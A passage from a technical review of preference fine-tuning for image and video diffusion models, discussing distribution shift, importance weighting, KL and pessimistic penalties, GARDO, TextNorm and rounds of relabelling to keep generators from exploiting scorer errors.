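| Diffusion-DPO | 6.03 | 31.1 | 22.9 |
| MaPO | 6.34 | 31.2 | 22.9 |

Training on the preferred images alone lowered all three scores. This training reduces the shift by moving the generator towards the rated images, but the preferred image in an old pair may be worse than what a newer generator already makes. MaPO and Diffusion-DPO, which also learn from the rejected images, avoided the drop in scores. They were nearly tied on the two scorers of human preference, as one would expect if MaPO's advantage depends on mismatch. MaPO also took 14.5% less time to train, partly because it doesn't run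 a second network.

A pair can also combine one image that is typical of the generator being tuned with one that is not. *SDPO* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) built such pairs for video. The preferred clip came from HunyuanVideo, a strong generator, and the rejected clip came from CogVideoX-2B, the weaker generator being tuned. The labels were reasonable because the quality gap was large, but the probabilities of both clips fell together during training, with little gap between them at first. A generator may therefore learn little from a correct label if it almost never produces anything like the preferred clip.

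### Fixed images and fresh ones

Taking the pairs from the generator itself removes the mismatch at the start, but tuning soon brings some of it back. An experiment from 2024 isolates this effect. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, used the same log-ratio as Diffusion-DPO, but trained it to match the score differences given by a frozen scorer. Their loss for a pair of images $a$ and $b$ is

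$$\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(b)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)} - \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

with each probability taken over the whole denoising path. They prove that the loss is zero exactly when the generator is the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective, here in its version for whole paths.

One run drew 51,200 images from untuned Stable Diffusion v1.4, scored them once and trained on that fixed set. The other drew 512 new images from the current generator in each of 100 rounds. Both runs used the same number of scored images and updates. The run with new images reached the fixed run's final score after about 10 rounds and kept improving, with either HPSv2 or PickScore as the scorer.

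The fixed images had come from the generator being tuned, so the gap must have developed during tuning. Deng and colleagues compared the two runs only on the scorer used in training, with 45 prompts for paintings of animals. The experiment shows that a fixed set limits how far tuning can raise a score, but people might not have preferred the higher-scoring pictures.

Choosing between old pairs and fresh images is harder when the labels come from people. The old pairs record human judgments, but of images that the generator may no longer make. Fresh images have no human labels, so a frozen scorer usually has to label them, which brings back the errors described in earlier sections. Yang and colleagues ran Diffusion-DPO for ten rounds on fresh videos ranked by a frozen scorer, and quality still declined from round to round.

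### The noise that datasets throw away

Diffusion-DPO also trains on half-finished images that the generator might never produce. Preference datasets store only finished images, so the method imitates an intermediate stage by mixing each image with new random noise. The original image was generated from one particular noise sample, and its actual intermediate stages may not have resembled that mixture.

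*Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PNAPO, a method that keeps the starting noise $x_T$ with each image $x_0$. PNAPO is for rectified flow, the kind of flow matching in which the path between noise and image is nearly straight, so an intermediate stage is close to $(1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_T$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. PNAPO applies a Diffusion-DPO loss at those points and compares how well the two networks predict the velocity $x_T - x_0$.

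The team generated two images for each of 20,000 user prompts with the model they were about to tune and used HPS-v2.1 to choose the better one. On FLUX, Diffusion-DPO raised the median HPS-v2.1 score (× 100) from 30.50 for the untuned model to 30.84. Using the stored noise raised it to 31.08. The full method, PNAPO, also varies $\beta$ with the score gap in each pair and the stage of training, and it reached 31.71. Varying $\beta$ without the stored noice gave only 30.96, so the two changes work better together. PNAPO used 35.2 GPU-hours, compared with 422.4 for Diffusion-DPO.

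HPS-v2.1 supplied the training labels, so its scores are weak evidence of human preference. On GenEval, which tests objects and their arrangement, PNAPO raised the score from 0.65 to 0.69, while Diffusion-DPO reached 0.66. In a user study, ten people judged 20 comparisons each and favoured PNAPO in 56% overall, 72% for visual appeal and 52% for matching the text. With 200 judgments, the margin of error is about seven points. If people were choosing between two images, only the result for visual appeal is clearly better than chance.

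Stored noise doesn't help with existing datasets. Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 are collections of finished images, and a photograph never had starting noise. Even if someone had saved the noise for another model's picture, the generator being tuned would turn it into a different picture. PNAPO therefore needs new images from the current model, and a scorer labeled them because new human labels cost more.

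### Making old labels count for new images

A developer who has only old labels can still use importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each rated image by $w = p/\mu$, the ratio that measures the shift. The weighted average loss over rated images then equals the plain average loss over the generator's own images, as long as $\mu$ is above zero wherever $p$ is.

In the earlier example of ordinary and garish pictures, tuning at $\beta = 0.2$ raised the garish share from 1% to 60%. If people had rated images from the untuned generator, an ordinary picture would get a weight of $0.40/0.99 \approx 0.4$ and a garish one $0.60/0.01 = 60$. Among 10,000 rated images, about 100 would be garish, and they would account for 60% of the total weight.

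The average is right in expectation, but it depends heavily on a few images. The effective sample size measures the cost. It is roughly the number of equally weighted images that would give an average with as little random error:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of images. Here it is about 280, so the 10,000 old labels provide about as much information as 280 labels on the tuned generator's own images would.

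The results are much worse for comparisons, because a pair's weight is the product of its two images' weights. The next table assumes that the pairs were formed at random.

| Pair | Share of rated pairs | Share of tuned generator's pairs | Weight | Number in 10,000 rated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary | 98% | 16% | 0.16 | 9,801 |
| One of each | 2% | 48% | 24 | 198 |
| Two garish | 0.01% | 36% | 3,600 | 1 |

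A single pair carries more than a third of the weight, and the effective sample size is about 8. If the annotator misjudged that pair, a scorer or generator trained on the weighted loss would learn the wrong preference between garish pictures.

Raising each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 flattens the weights, which reduces the random error but gives up part of the correction. For single images, $\eta = 0.5$ changes the weights to 0.64 and 7.7 and raises the effective sample size to about 5,000. But the garish pictures then make up only 11% of the weighted data instead of 60%, so the loss reflects the wrong mixture.

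SDPO's weights do not fully correct for the mismatch between the pairs and the current generator, although Yang and colleagues describe their method as importance sampling that does. For each denoising step, SDPO computes a ratio $w$ that compares the step's probability under the current generator with its probability under the noising process or an older version of the generator. It then inverts this ratio, clips it to between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$, and uses the larger of the pair's two values to scale both log-ratios inside the loss.

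This multiplier stays under 2 for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, but the garish pictures would need a weight of 60. Because of the inversion, the multiplier also grows when an image becomes less probable, whereas an ordinary importance weight would shrink. SDPO is therefore better understood as a way to keep training stable.

SDPO stabilises training well. The team tuned CogVideoX-2B on 10,000 human-ranked pairs of its own videos and measured quality with VBench, an automatic benchmark on which the untuned model scored 80.91. After 500 steps, Diffusion-DPO scored 81.16 and SDPO 81.53. After 1,000 steps, Diffusion-DPO had fallen to 67.28, while SDPO scored 81.68. When people ranked videos from four versions of the model for 200 prompts, they put SDPO's first 67% of the time.

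Those pairs came from the model being tuned, so videos from outside generators didn't cause the collapse. The collapse seems to depend partly on which denoising steps are used in training. The ratio $w$ was lowest at the steps with little noise, where training fluctuated, and approached 1 in the middle of the range. Restricting Diffusion-DPO to the middle steps gave higher and steadier scores, though training still collapsed eventually.

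### Weighting the scorer's training data

Weights can also be used to train a separate scorer. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) did this for language models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They tune the model for a while, retrain the scorer using only the original labels, weighted for the current model, and then continue tuning with the new scorer.

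A scorer trained without weighting can stay wrong even with unlimited data. If it is too simple to match people's ratings everywhere, its errors will fall where the training data is thin. Weighting the data moves those errors away from the images the generator now produces.

On a summarisation task, a small model tuned in the usual way beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and three stages of the corrected method raised this to 73.6%. A large scorer judged the summaries in place of people. The weights may account for only part of the gain, because the method also changes the KL penalty at each stage so that it measures departure from the latest model instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary tuning, 67.5% with the new KL penalty alone, 68.6% with two stages of the full method, and 71.7% with three.

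The weights in these experiments were also very flat. Ackermann and colleagues set $\eta = 0.001$, so a pair that has become a million times more probable gets at most 1.4% more weight. They accept this bias because sharper weights are noisier when data is limited.

The method would be harder to use on image scorers because it needs the probability of every rated output under the model that produced it. A language model can compute this exactly. Pick-a-Pic's images come from several diffusion models at many guidance settings, so developers would need the classifier estimate described earlier, and its errors would directly affect the weights.

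### Kinds of image that nobody rated

Weighting only changes how much each existing label counts. If the rated images include no garish pictures, there are no labels to give a weight of 60, and the weighted loss covers only the 40% of the tuned generator's output that is ordinary, however many labels there are.

Ackermann and colleagues note that language models meet the formal condition for weighting because they give every possible text nonzero probability. Meeting this condition helps little in practice, because a kind of picture can have nonzero probability under $\mu$ and still be missing from the labelled images.

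The average weight reveals gaps in the ratings' coverage. It is about 1 if the rated images cover everything the generator makes. If the rated set has no garish pictures, each ordinary one gets a weight of 0.4, so the average is 0.4. The missing 0.6 is the share of the generator's output that no label covers. Rescaling the weights to average 1, a common way to steady the estimate, hides this gap. Developers can close it only by keeping the generator from making garish pictures or by having people rate some of them.

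## Restraining the generator where the scorer is unreliable

Keeping a generator away from pictures that nobody has rated takes no new labels. It does take some way of telling which pictures those are, and the KL penalty has none, because it applies to every departure from the reference model, good or bad. Newer methods estimate where the scorer is unreliable and restrain the generator there. (Other methods use such estimates the opposite way, to find images worth showing to people.)

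### One penalty for every image

Under the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective, two images with equal scores keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. If the reference model makes one such image 100 times less often than the other, so does the tuned generator, whatever the value of $\beta$. The rarer image has to score $4.6\beta$ higher to become as common. The penalty requires this same lead whether the rarer image is excellent or is a garish one that the scorer overrates.

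He and colleagues measured this drawback on a counting task. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps to draw the right number of objects, using prompts that asked for one to nine, then tested it on ten and eleven.

| | Accuracy on the trained task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
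| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The stronger penalty kept the generator from learning to draw ten objects, which the reference model almost never does. The weaker penalty lowered the score on the trained task by 21 points but barely lowered it on new numbers of objects. A mild penalty may therefore slow tuning without preventing the generator from learning to draw new kinds of pictures.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that the penalty slowed the rise of the score in their runs, but once a penalised run reached the same score as an unpenalised one, its pictures had much the same faults. Preference scorers led to recurring styles and colours, and object tests led to missing backgrounds. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long these faults take to appear.

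That judgement was made by eye, and measurements from He and colleagues count against it. They also tuned on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that trains the velocity directly. Without a penalty, the generator reached 0.94 on GenEval after 400 steps, while its HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 5.66. With $\beta = 0.04$, it needed 1,200 steps to reach 0.90, but its HPSv3 score was 10.04. Gaining the last 0.04 on GenEval could lower HPSv3 unusually sharply, though hardly enough to explain that gap. The Flow-GRPO runs described earlier also count against the judgement, since the penalty preserved variety at a nearly equal PickScore. Still, the penalised DiffusionNFT run's HPSv3 score fell from 11.51 at step 400 to 10.04 at step 1,200, so quality was probably declining even with the penalty.

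Liang and colleagues prefer to add a second scorer to the target. Tuning on GenEval and HPS together kept the backgrounds that were lost when tuning on GenEval alone. The shortcuts still came back with long enough training, and the team still advises stopping early. Hong and colleagues also got their best results with several scorers. When they tuned the larger Janus-Pro on HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward together, its weighted total on WISE was 0.5225, compared with 0.4685 untuned and 0.4514 after tuning on HPS alone. However, a weighted sum of frozen scorers is also a frozen scorer and has its own errors.

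### Subtracting the uncertainty from the score

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, keep the KL penalty and also subtract an uncertainty estimate $u(x)$ from the score. Their generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[r(x) - u(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

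Pessimistic tuning rewards the generator according to the lowest value an image could have, given the scorer's uncertainty. The KL penalty can't do this, because an image can be typical of the reference model and still unlike anything in the rated set. The uncertainty estimate can't replace the KL penalty either, because it contains no information about what a coherent image looks like.

The method's main assumption is that $u$ really does bound the scorer's error. With high probability, $|r(x) - v(x)| \le u(x)$ has to hold for every image that the pretrained model can make, where $v$ is the true value. With $e = r - v$ as before, the ideal solution becomes

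$$\hat p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{v(x)/\beta}\, e^{(e(x) - u(x))/\beta}$$

Since $e$ never exceeds $u$, the last factor is at most 1, and no image gains weight from being overrated. But high uncertainty lowers an image's weight even when its score is perfectly accurate, so good unfamiliar images lose weight along with bad ones.

The garish pictures from the earlier example had a true value of −1 and a score of +1, and at $\beta = 0.2$ their share of the output rose from 1% to 60%. Suppose the uncertainty $u$ is zero for ordinary pictures. If $u = 2$ for garish ones, matching the full error in their score, their share drops below 0.01%. If $u = 1$, their penalised score equals that of ordinary pictures and their share stays at 1%. If $u = 0.5$, a quarter of the true error, their share rises only to 11%. A rough estimate of uncertainty can therefore help a good deal, provided it is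 larger for the overrated pictures than for the others.

**The guarantee.** Write $J$ for the KL-penalised objective with true values, $\hat J$ for the same objective with $r - u$, and $\hat p$ for the generator that maximises $\hat J$. For any rival generator $p'$,

$$J(p') - J(\hat p) = \big[J(p') - \hat J(p')\big] + \big[\hat J(p') - \hat J(\hat p)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat p) - J(\hat p)\big]$$

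The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat p$ maximises $\hat J$. Nor can the last, because $r - u$ never exceeds $v$. That leaves the first bracket, which is at most twice the rival's average uncertainty. Uehara and colleagues then express this bound in terms of the rated images:

$$J(p') - J(\hat p) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{p'}[u] \;\le\; 2\sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[u^2]}, \qquad C = \max_x \frac{p'(x)}{\mu(x)}$$

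The tuned generator is thus nearly as good as any rival whose images the rated set covers well. $C$ is the rival's largest value of the ratio that measures distribution shift. If true values run from 0 to 1, the typical uncertainty on rated images is 0.05, and the rival makes no kind of image more than four times as often as it occurs in the rated set, the bound is 0.2. If $C$ is 60 instead, the bound is 0.77, which is almost uninformative.

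A refined version of the theorem allows some extrapolation when true value is a weighted sum of features the scorer can compute. The rated images then have to cover the features that matter, but not every combination of them, so $\hat p$ can beat the best image in the dataset.

Both versions assume that the scorer could match true preference exactly with the right weights, and that the data are noisy ratings of single images. For scorers trained on pairs, such as PickScore, the bound would have to cover differences in score between images.

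To estimate $u$, the team tried two constructions. One uses the scorer's last layer of features. With $k(x, x')$ as a measure of how similar two images' features are,

$$u(x) = c\,\sqrt{k(x, x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}(x)}$$

where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the new image's similarity to each rated image, $\mathbf{K}$ holds the similarities among the rated images, and $c$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The subtracted term is large when the rated set contains similar images, which makes $u$ small. The other construction trains several copies of the scorer on random resamples of the data and uses the lowest of their scores. If four copies give an image 6.8, 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1, it gets 6.8. If they give it 5.6, 6.1, 7.9 and 8.4, the average is slightly higher, but it gets only 5.6.

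In their image experiment, Uehara and colleagues used an existing aesthetics predictor to label 255,490 photographs from AVA, a dataset for aesthetics research. They fitted a deliberately simpler scorer to those labels and tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on it with prompts such as "cat" and "dog". They tested the results without human judges, taking an image's "true" value to be the original predictor's score, or zero if LLaVA, a vision-language model, couldn't find the requested object.

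Ordinary tuning, with the same KL weight but no uncertainty term, shows the familiar rise and fall in average true value, which was 5.79 before tuning and 6.23, 6.87, 6.48 and 0.20 at four successive checkpoints. Of 400 images, none lacked the requested object at the first two checkpoints, but 50 did at the third and 389 at the fourth. Pessimistic tuning with either estimate of $u$ got higher true values than ordinary tuning.

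The collapse has little to do with aesthetics, though. Excluding the zeros, images at the last two checkpoints average about 7.4 and 7.3, higher than at any earlier point. The predictor still rated the pictures as attractive, but they no longer showed a cat. The fitted scorer never used the prompt, so the failure came from what the target left out. Subtracting uncertainty probably helped by keeping the pictures closer to ordinary photographs. The team also chose each method's best checkpoint by the true value, which a developer with no new labels couldn't do.

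### GARDO and the selective penalty

He and colleagues start from the idea that only images with misleading scores need a penalty. Their method, GARDO (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization), tunes the generator on one score and uses two other scorers, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, only to decide which images to penalise.

For each prompt, the generator makes 24 images. Every scorer then ranks the images in the batch, and an image's win rate under a scorer is the share of the others that it beats. Win rates make scorers with different scales comparable. The uncertainty estimate is the win rate under the tuned score minus the mean win rate under the two auxiliary scorers:

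$$U(x) = w_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_1(x) + w_2(x)\big)$$

If an image beats 90% of the batch on the tuned score but only 30% and 40% on the auxiliaries, then $U = 0.9 - 0.35 = 0.55$, a large gap that probably brings a penalty. An image with win rates of 0.9 on the tuned score and 0.85 and 0.95 on the auxiliaries has a gap of zero. One with 0.3 on the tuned score and 0.8 and 0.9 on the auxiliaries has a gap of −0.55 and gets no penalty, although the scorers disagree just as much as in the first case. This is sensible, since tuning doesn't make the generator produce more of the images that the tuned score underrates. The formula doesn't measure disagreement between the auxiliaries, so a tuned win rate of 0.9 with auxiliary win rates of 0 and 0.7 also gives 0.55.

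GARDO then applies the KL penalty to the 10% of images with the largest gaps, about two in a group of 24. The rest get no penalty. During training, this share grows by a tenth if a batch's mean gap is above every value in a window of 20 recent epochs, and shrinks by a tenth if it is below every value.

This last rule looks weak as published. Every comparison without a tie has exactly one winner, so the average win rate over a batch is about one half under any scorer. The mean gap in the published formula is therefore zero unless some scores tie, so the rule responds to ties rather than to how far the generator has drifted.

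A more serious limitation of win rates is that they compare images only with others in the same batch. If every image in the batch has become garish, garishness no longer affects the rankings and doesn't show up in the gap. For the same reason, a scorer's accuracy recovers after a complete collapse.

**The moving reference.** GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 steps at most. A run of 2,000 steps therefore has about 20 replacements or more. This removes the drag of an outdated reference, but it also removes any limit on the total distance travelled. Suppose that an ordinary penalty applied to all images and that each stage reached its ideal solution. Every stage would multiply an image's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $n$ stages

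$$p_n(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{n\,r(x)/\beta}$$

This is the solution for a penalty $n$ times weaker. In the garish example with $\beta = 1$, the garish share would be 2.7% after one stage, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. Real stages stop far short of the ideal, so the build-up is slower, but the penalty does not stop it.

Finally, GARDO rewards variety. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with DINOv3, a general vision model. A high-scoring image that nearly copies another therefore ends up with an advantage close to zero. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged so that it doesn't reward low-scoring images for being unusual.

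The table shows results for 2,000 steps of tuning on GenEval. The uniform-penalty run also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, uniform penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
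| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
| GARDO, $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised run on GenEval and avoided most of the damage that run caused. But the uniform penalty did better on all three preference scorers, and GARDO ended below the untuned model on PickScore and HPSv3. GARDO's advantage over the uniform penalty was a higher GenEval score after the same number of steps. The case for GARDO is stronger with DiffusionNFT. After 400 steps it scored 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3, against 0.72 and 11.51 for a uniform penalty with the same $\beta$, although diversity fell to 14.57. On the counting task, GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the run without a penalty.

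GARDO's score on a second target, the accuracy of text in images, rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400. Quality continued to decline slowly over those extra 800 steps, with HPSv3 falling from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60.

He and colleagues also separately tested dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. Leaving this step out of the unpenalised GenEval run raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, so the division seems to have been a minor cause of the damage in that run.

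The evidence from these experiments is limited. All the results are scorer ratings, and two of the scorers, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score, also determined which images got a penalty. GenEval and text accuracy test for objects and lettering, so tuning a generator on them can make its pictures worse even if no scorer extrapolates badly. Only one experiment used a preference scorer as the target. In that experiment, GARDO tuned FLUX on HPSv2 and did better on other scorers than both Flow-GRPO and the untuned model.

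The published runs also don't show that choosing the right images matters. A penalty of 0.04 on a tenth of the images averages 0.004 per image, less than half the uniform penalty of 0.01 in the table. Some of GARDO's speed may therefore come from a lighter penalty and a more recently updated reference model. Penalising a random tenth of the images, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the choice of images contributes.

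### TextNorm and the scores for other prompts

A scorer can also serve as a check on itself. TextNorm, the corrected score that Kim and colleagues developed with the TIA2 benchmark, asks whether the image fits its own prompt better than it fits similar prompts that mean something else. For "a photo of two dogs", these could be "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". Simple rules can write such alternatives for simple prompts, and the team had GPT-4 write them for the rest. With alternatives $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the new score is

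$$\tilde r(x, c) = \frac{e^{r(x, c)/\tau}}{e^{r(x, c)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{r(x, c_i)/\tau}}$$

It lies between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small lead counts. Kim and colleagues give example ImageReward scores for two images generated from the prompt "a deer and an orange".

| Prompt given to the scorer | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| a deer and an orange | 1.750 | 0.377 |
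| a deer | −0.028 | 1.097 |
| a deer and two oranges | 0.867 | −0.906 |
| a deer-like orange | 1.454 | 0.125 |
| an orange-like deer | 1.023 | 0.225 |

At $\tau = 1$, the first image scores 0.36 and the second 0.20. At $\tau = 0.25$, they score 0.72 and 0.05. The second image fits "a deer" better than its own prompt, so a low temperature brings its score close to zero. The first still scores fairly well, but "a deer-like orange" also fits it, which lowers its score.

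If a scorer adds the same bonus to an image under every prompt, such as one for strong colour, the bonus multiplies the top and bottom of the formula's fraction by the same factor and cancels out. TextNorm therefore removes one of the most common kinds of exploitable error. It also removes credit for real quality, so a beautiful picture of a deer and an orange gets no more credit than an ugly one unless the beauty affects the scorer's ratings differently under different prompts.

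Kim and colleagues then combine ImageReward and PickScore. They normalise each one, take the mean $\bar r$, and can subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$\bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}(\tilde r_i - \bar r)^2$$

At $\lambda = 1$, subtracting the variance penalty from the mean gives $0.75 - 0.0025 \approx 0.75$ for normalised scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and $0.55 - 0.16 = 0.39$ for scores of 0.95 and 0.15. The penalty is small unless the scorers disagree sharply. The variance of two scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25.

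On TIA2, PickScore alone had an average AUROC of 0.764. Normalising over random prompts lowered it to 0.641, normalising over GPT-4's alternatives raised it to 0.780, and adding the ensemble raised it to 0.822. Most of the gain came with the last step, which added a second scorer, ImageReward, as well as the ensemble, so the ablation can't separate the effect of the second scorer from the effect of penalising disagreement. For the 300 two-object prompts, over half the benchmark, the team used the plain mean with no disagreement penalty. The team also tuned $\tau$ and $\lambda$ lightly on TIA2, so the results may be slightly inflated.

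The gain was larger at the top of the ranking. TextNorm's average precision among the top five of 50 images was 0.877 on the counting prompts, compared with 0.711 for PickScore.

Unlike GARDO, TextNorm has a human evaluation. Three annotators compared 60 sets of four images, judging TextNorm's generator against the untuned model or one tuned on ImageReward or PickScore. After supervised tuning on high-scoring images, TextNorm's generator won on matching the prompt about twice as often as it lost, and its image quality was about equal or slightly better. After reinforcement learning, its lead on matching the prompt was larger, but its images looked worse.

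Kim and colleagues suspect that the benchmark is the cause, since they set TextNorm's parameters using its labels, and its annotators judged mainly whether images matched their prompts. But TextNorm also cancels prompt-independent quality, which seems at least as likely a cause. No choice of $\tau$ would restore that quality, so a developer would have to add a separate score for it.

### Whether scorers disagree where they are wrong

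GARDO, TextNorm's disagreement penalty and the resampled copies of a scorer in pessimistic tuning all rely on disagreement as a sign of error. If two scorers on the same scale have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ on an image, their difference is $e_1 - e_2$, because the true value cancels. An error that both share cancels too. Suppose that the errors vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$. The correlation between the first scorer's error and the difference between the two scores is then

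$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

If two scorers' errors are uncorrelated and equally variable, the difference between their scores has a correlation of 0.71 with the first scorer's error, so it is a useful warning. That correlation falls to 0.5 when the correlation between the errors, $\rho$, is 0.5. At $\rho = 0.8$ it is 0.32, and the difference accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the first scorer's error.

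Scorers of human preference seem to share errors. ImageReward and an aesthetics predictor both favoured the oversaturated pictures that Wang and colleagues got by tuning FLUX on HPSv2. GARDO uses scorers of these two kinds to detect images that the score used for tuning overrates, but they would have done little to flag these pictures.

They may be no better at detecting malformed objects. In the artefact test from Hong and colleagues, Aesthetic Score rated the clean image higher in only 42% of pairs and ImageReward in 66%, not counting ties. Averaging the two gives the clean images a win rate of 0.54 and the flawed ones 0.45. If the flaw doesn't affect the tuned score, a flawed image's gap would on average be only about 0.09 larger than a clean one's. Other causes of a gap, such as a plain picture that happens to contain perfect lettering, would easily obscure that difference.

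Resampled copies of one scorer share a network design and nearly all their data, so they will tend to agree even where the design or a consistent bias in the labels makes them wrong. Using different networks should help. For example, HPSv3 pushed a generator towards strong colour and DiT-Reward towards muted colour, so they might well disagree about both kinds of picture.

He and colleagues could answer that their auxiliaries don't have to be good judges. GARDO never tunes on them directly, so training gives the generator little reward for exploiting their errors. A false alarm does little harm, because it only draws one image back towards a recent copy of the generator. The auxiliaries do have to beat chance at finding overrated images, and the results suggest they do. At the same GenEval score, GARDO's pictures scored much higher than the unpenalised run's on PickScore and HPSv3, neither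 of which is used to choose the images. He and colleagues also publish examples of images with large gaps, which scored high on the target and very low elsewhere.

This is a good answer for most of the targets tested. A lettering test ignores blurred backgrounds, for example, so almost any general scorer can detect flaws that it misses. The answer is much weaker when the target is itself a scorer of human preference, because the auxiliaries largely favor the same images, and the only evidence for that case is a single FLUX experiment. The examples' low scores elsewhere also result partly from how they were chosen, since the gap is large precisely when the auxiliaries rank an image low.

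Researchers could test this more directly with TIA2's existing human labels by checking whether PickScore's mistakes are concentrated among the images that ImageReward ranks very differently. However, all of TIA2's images come from an untuned generator. Even if disagreement between the two scorers helps identify mistakes on those images, both could make the same mistake on images that only a tuned generator produces.

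## Labelling new outputs in rounds and retraining the scorer

Comparing two scorers won't reveal a mistake they share, but people can spot it. A developer can pause tuning from time to time, have people judge the generator's current images, and retrain the scorer on their choices before resuming. Each such cycle is a relabelling round. The scorer stays frozen between rounds, so the generator can still exploit its mistakes until the scorer is retrained.

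### The steps of a round

*Seedream 2.0* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese-English image generator from ByteDance, describes a loop of this kind. With the details filled in, one round goes as follows:

1. The developers tune the generator against the current scorer and save checkpoints along the way.
2. They choose one or more checkpoints and generate images for a set of prompts.
3. They arrange the images in pairs, and annotators choose the better image in each.
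4. They retrain the scorer on the new labels, usually together with the old ones, and test it on new pairs that they kept out of training.
5. They resume tuning with the retrained scorer.

The choice of checkpoint limits what the scorer can learn from the labels. In the garish-picture example, only a pair with one garish and one ordinary picture can correct the scorer's error. The table shows how many of 1,000 labelled pairs would have one of each. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger tuning.

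| Checkpoint | Both pictures from the checkpoint | One from the checkpoint, one from the untuned generator |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 52 | 36 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 480 | 598 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 9 | 986 |

At $\beta = 1$, garish pictures still rarely turn up. At $\beta = 0.1$, the collapse hides the error unless the pairs include untuned pictures. The middle checkpoint works well with or without them, but developers who don't yet know about the error can't tell which checkpoint that is. They may also have little time to catch it. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a video generator left the range of its scorer's training data within a few hundred updates. It is therefore safer to sample several checkpoints from one run and compare some of their pictures with the untuned generator's.

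### Why new images need comparing with old ones

Pairs of new and old images have a further use. Suppose that annotators compare old images only with each other and new images only with each other. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score differences within pairs, so the scorer could shift every new image by the same amount $k$,

$$r'(x, c) = r(x, c) + k \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is new}],$$

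and fit the labels equally well. If $k$ is positive, the next stage of tuning moves the generator further towards the new kind of image. If $k$ is negative, it moves the generator back. The labels contain no information about $k$, so its value depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

A modest number of pairs that match a new image against an old one fixes this. If the images within each set are about equally good and people prefer the old image in 73% of the pairs, $k$ should be about −1, because $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. With 400 pairs, the estimate of $k$ would usually be within 0.2 of the right value if the gap is similar from prompt to prompt. Pairs of two new images are still necessary, because GRPO relies on the scorer to rank images from the same generator.

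### What to do with the old labels

New labels are usually few compared with the old ones. HPSv3's training set has 1.52 million pairs, so 5,000 new pairs would make up 0.3% of the combined data and have little influence on the scorer. The developers could give the new pairs half the total weight, but each would then count about 300 times as much as an old pair, and the network might memorise the new ones.

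Training on the new labels alone avoids this dilution but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from earlier examples. Forgetting matters because a corrected scorer may push the generator back towards older kinds of picture, which the scorer must then rank correctly. Keeping the old labels takes extra computing time, but they remain valid unless people's standards have changed, and they seldom contradict the new ones because they mostly concern different images.

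The developers must also decide whether to continue from the tuned generator or go back to the untuned one. Suppose they have corrected the scorer, but the generator already makes garish pictures 99.6% of the time. Only about one in ten groups of 24 images would include an ordinary picture, so GRPO would rarely have one to reinforce. Restarting from the untuned generator avoids this problem but discards any real progress from the earlier tuning. An intermediate checkpoint may be a good compromise.

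Scores from different rounds aren't comparable, because each retraining can change the scorer's scale and zero point. Developers can find out whether a round helped by having people compare images from the generator before and after it.

### What developers report

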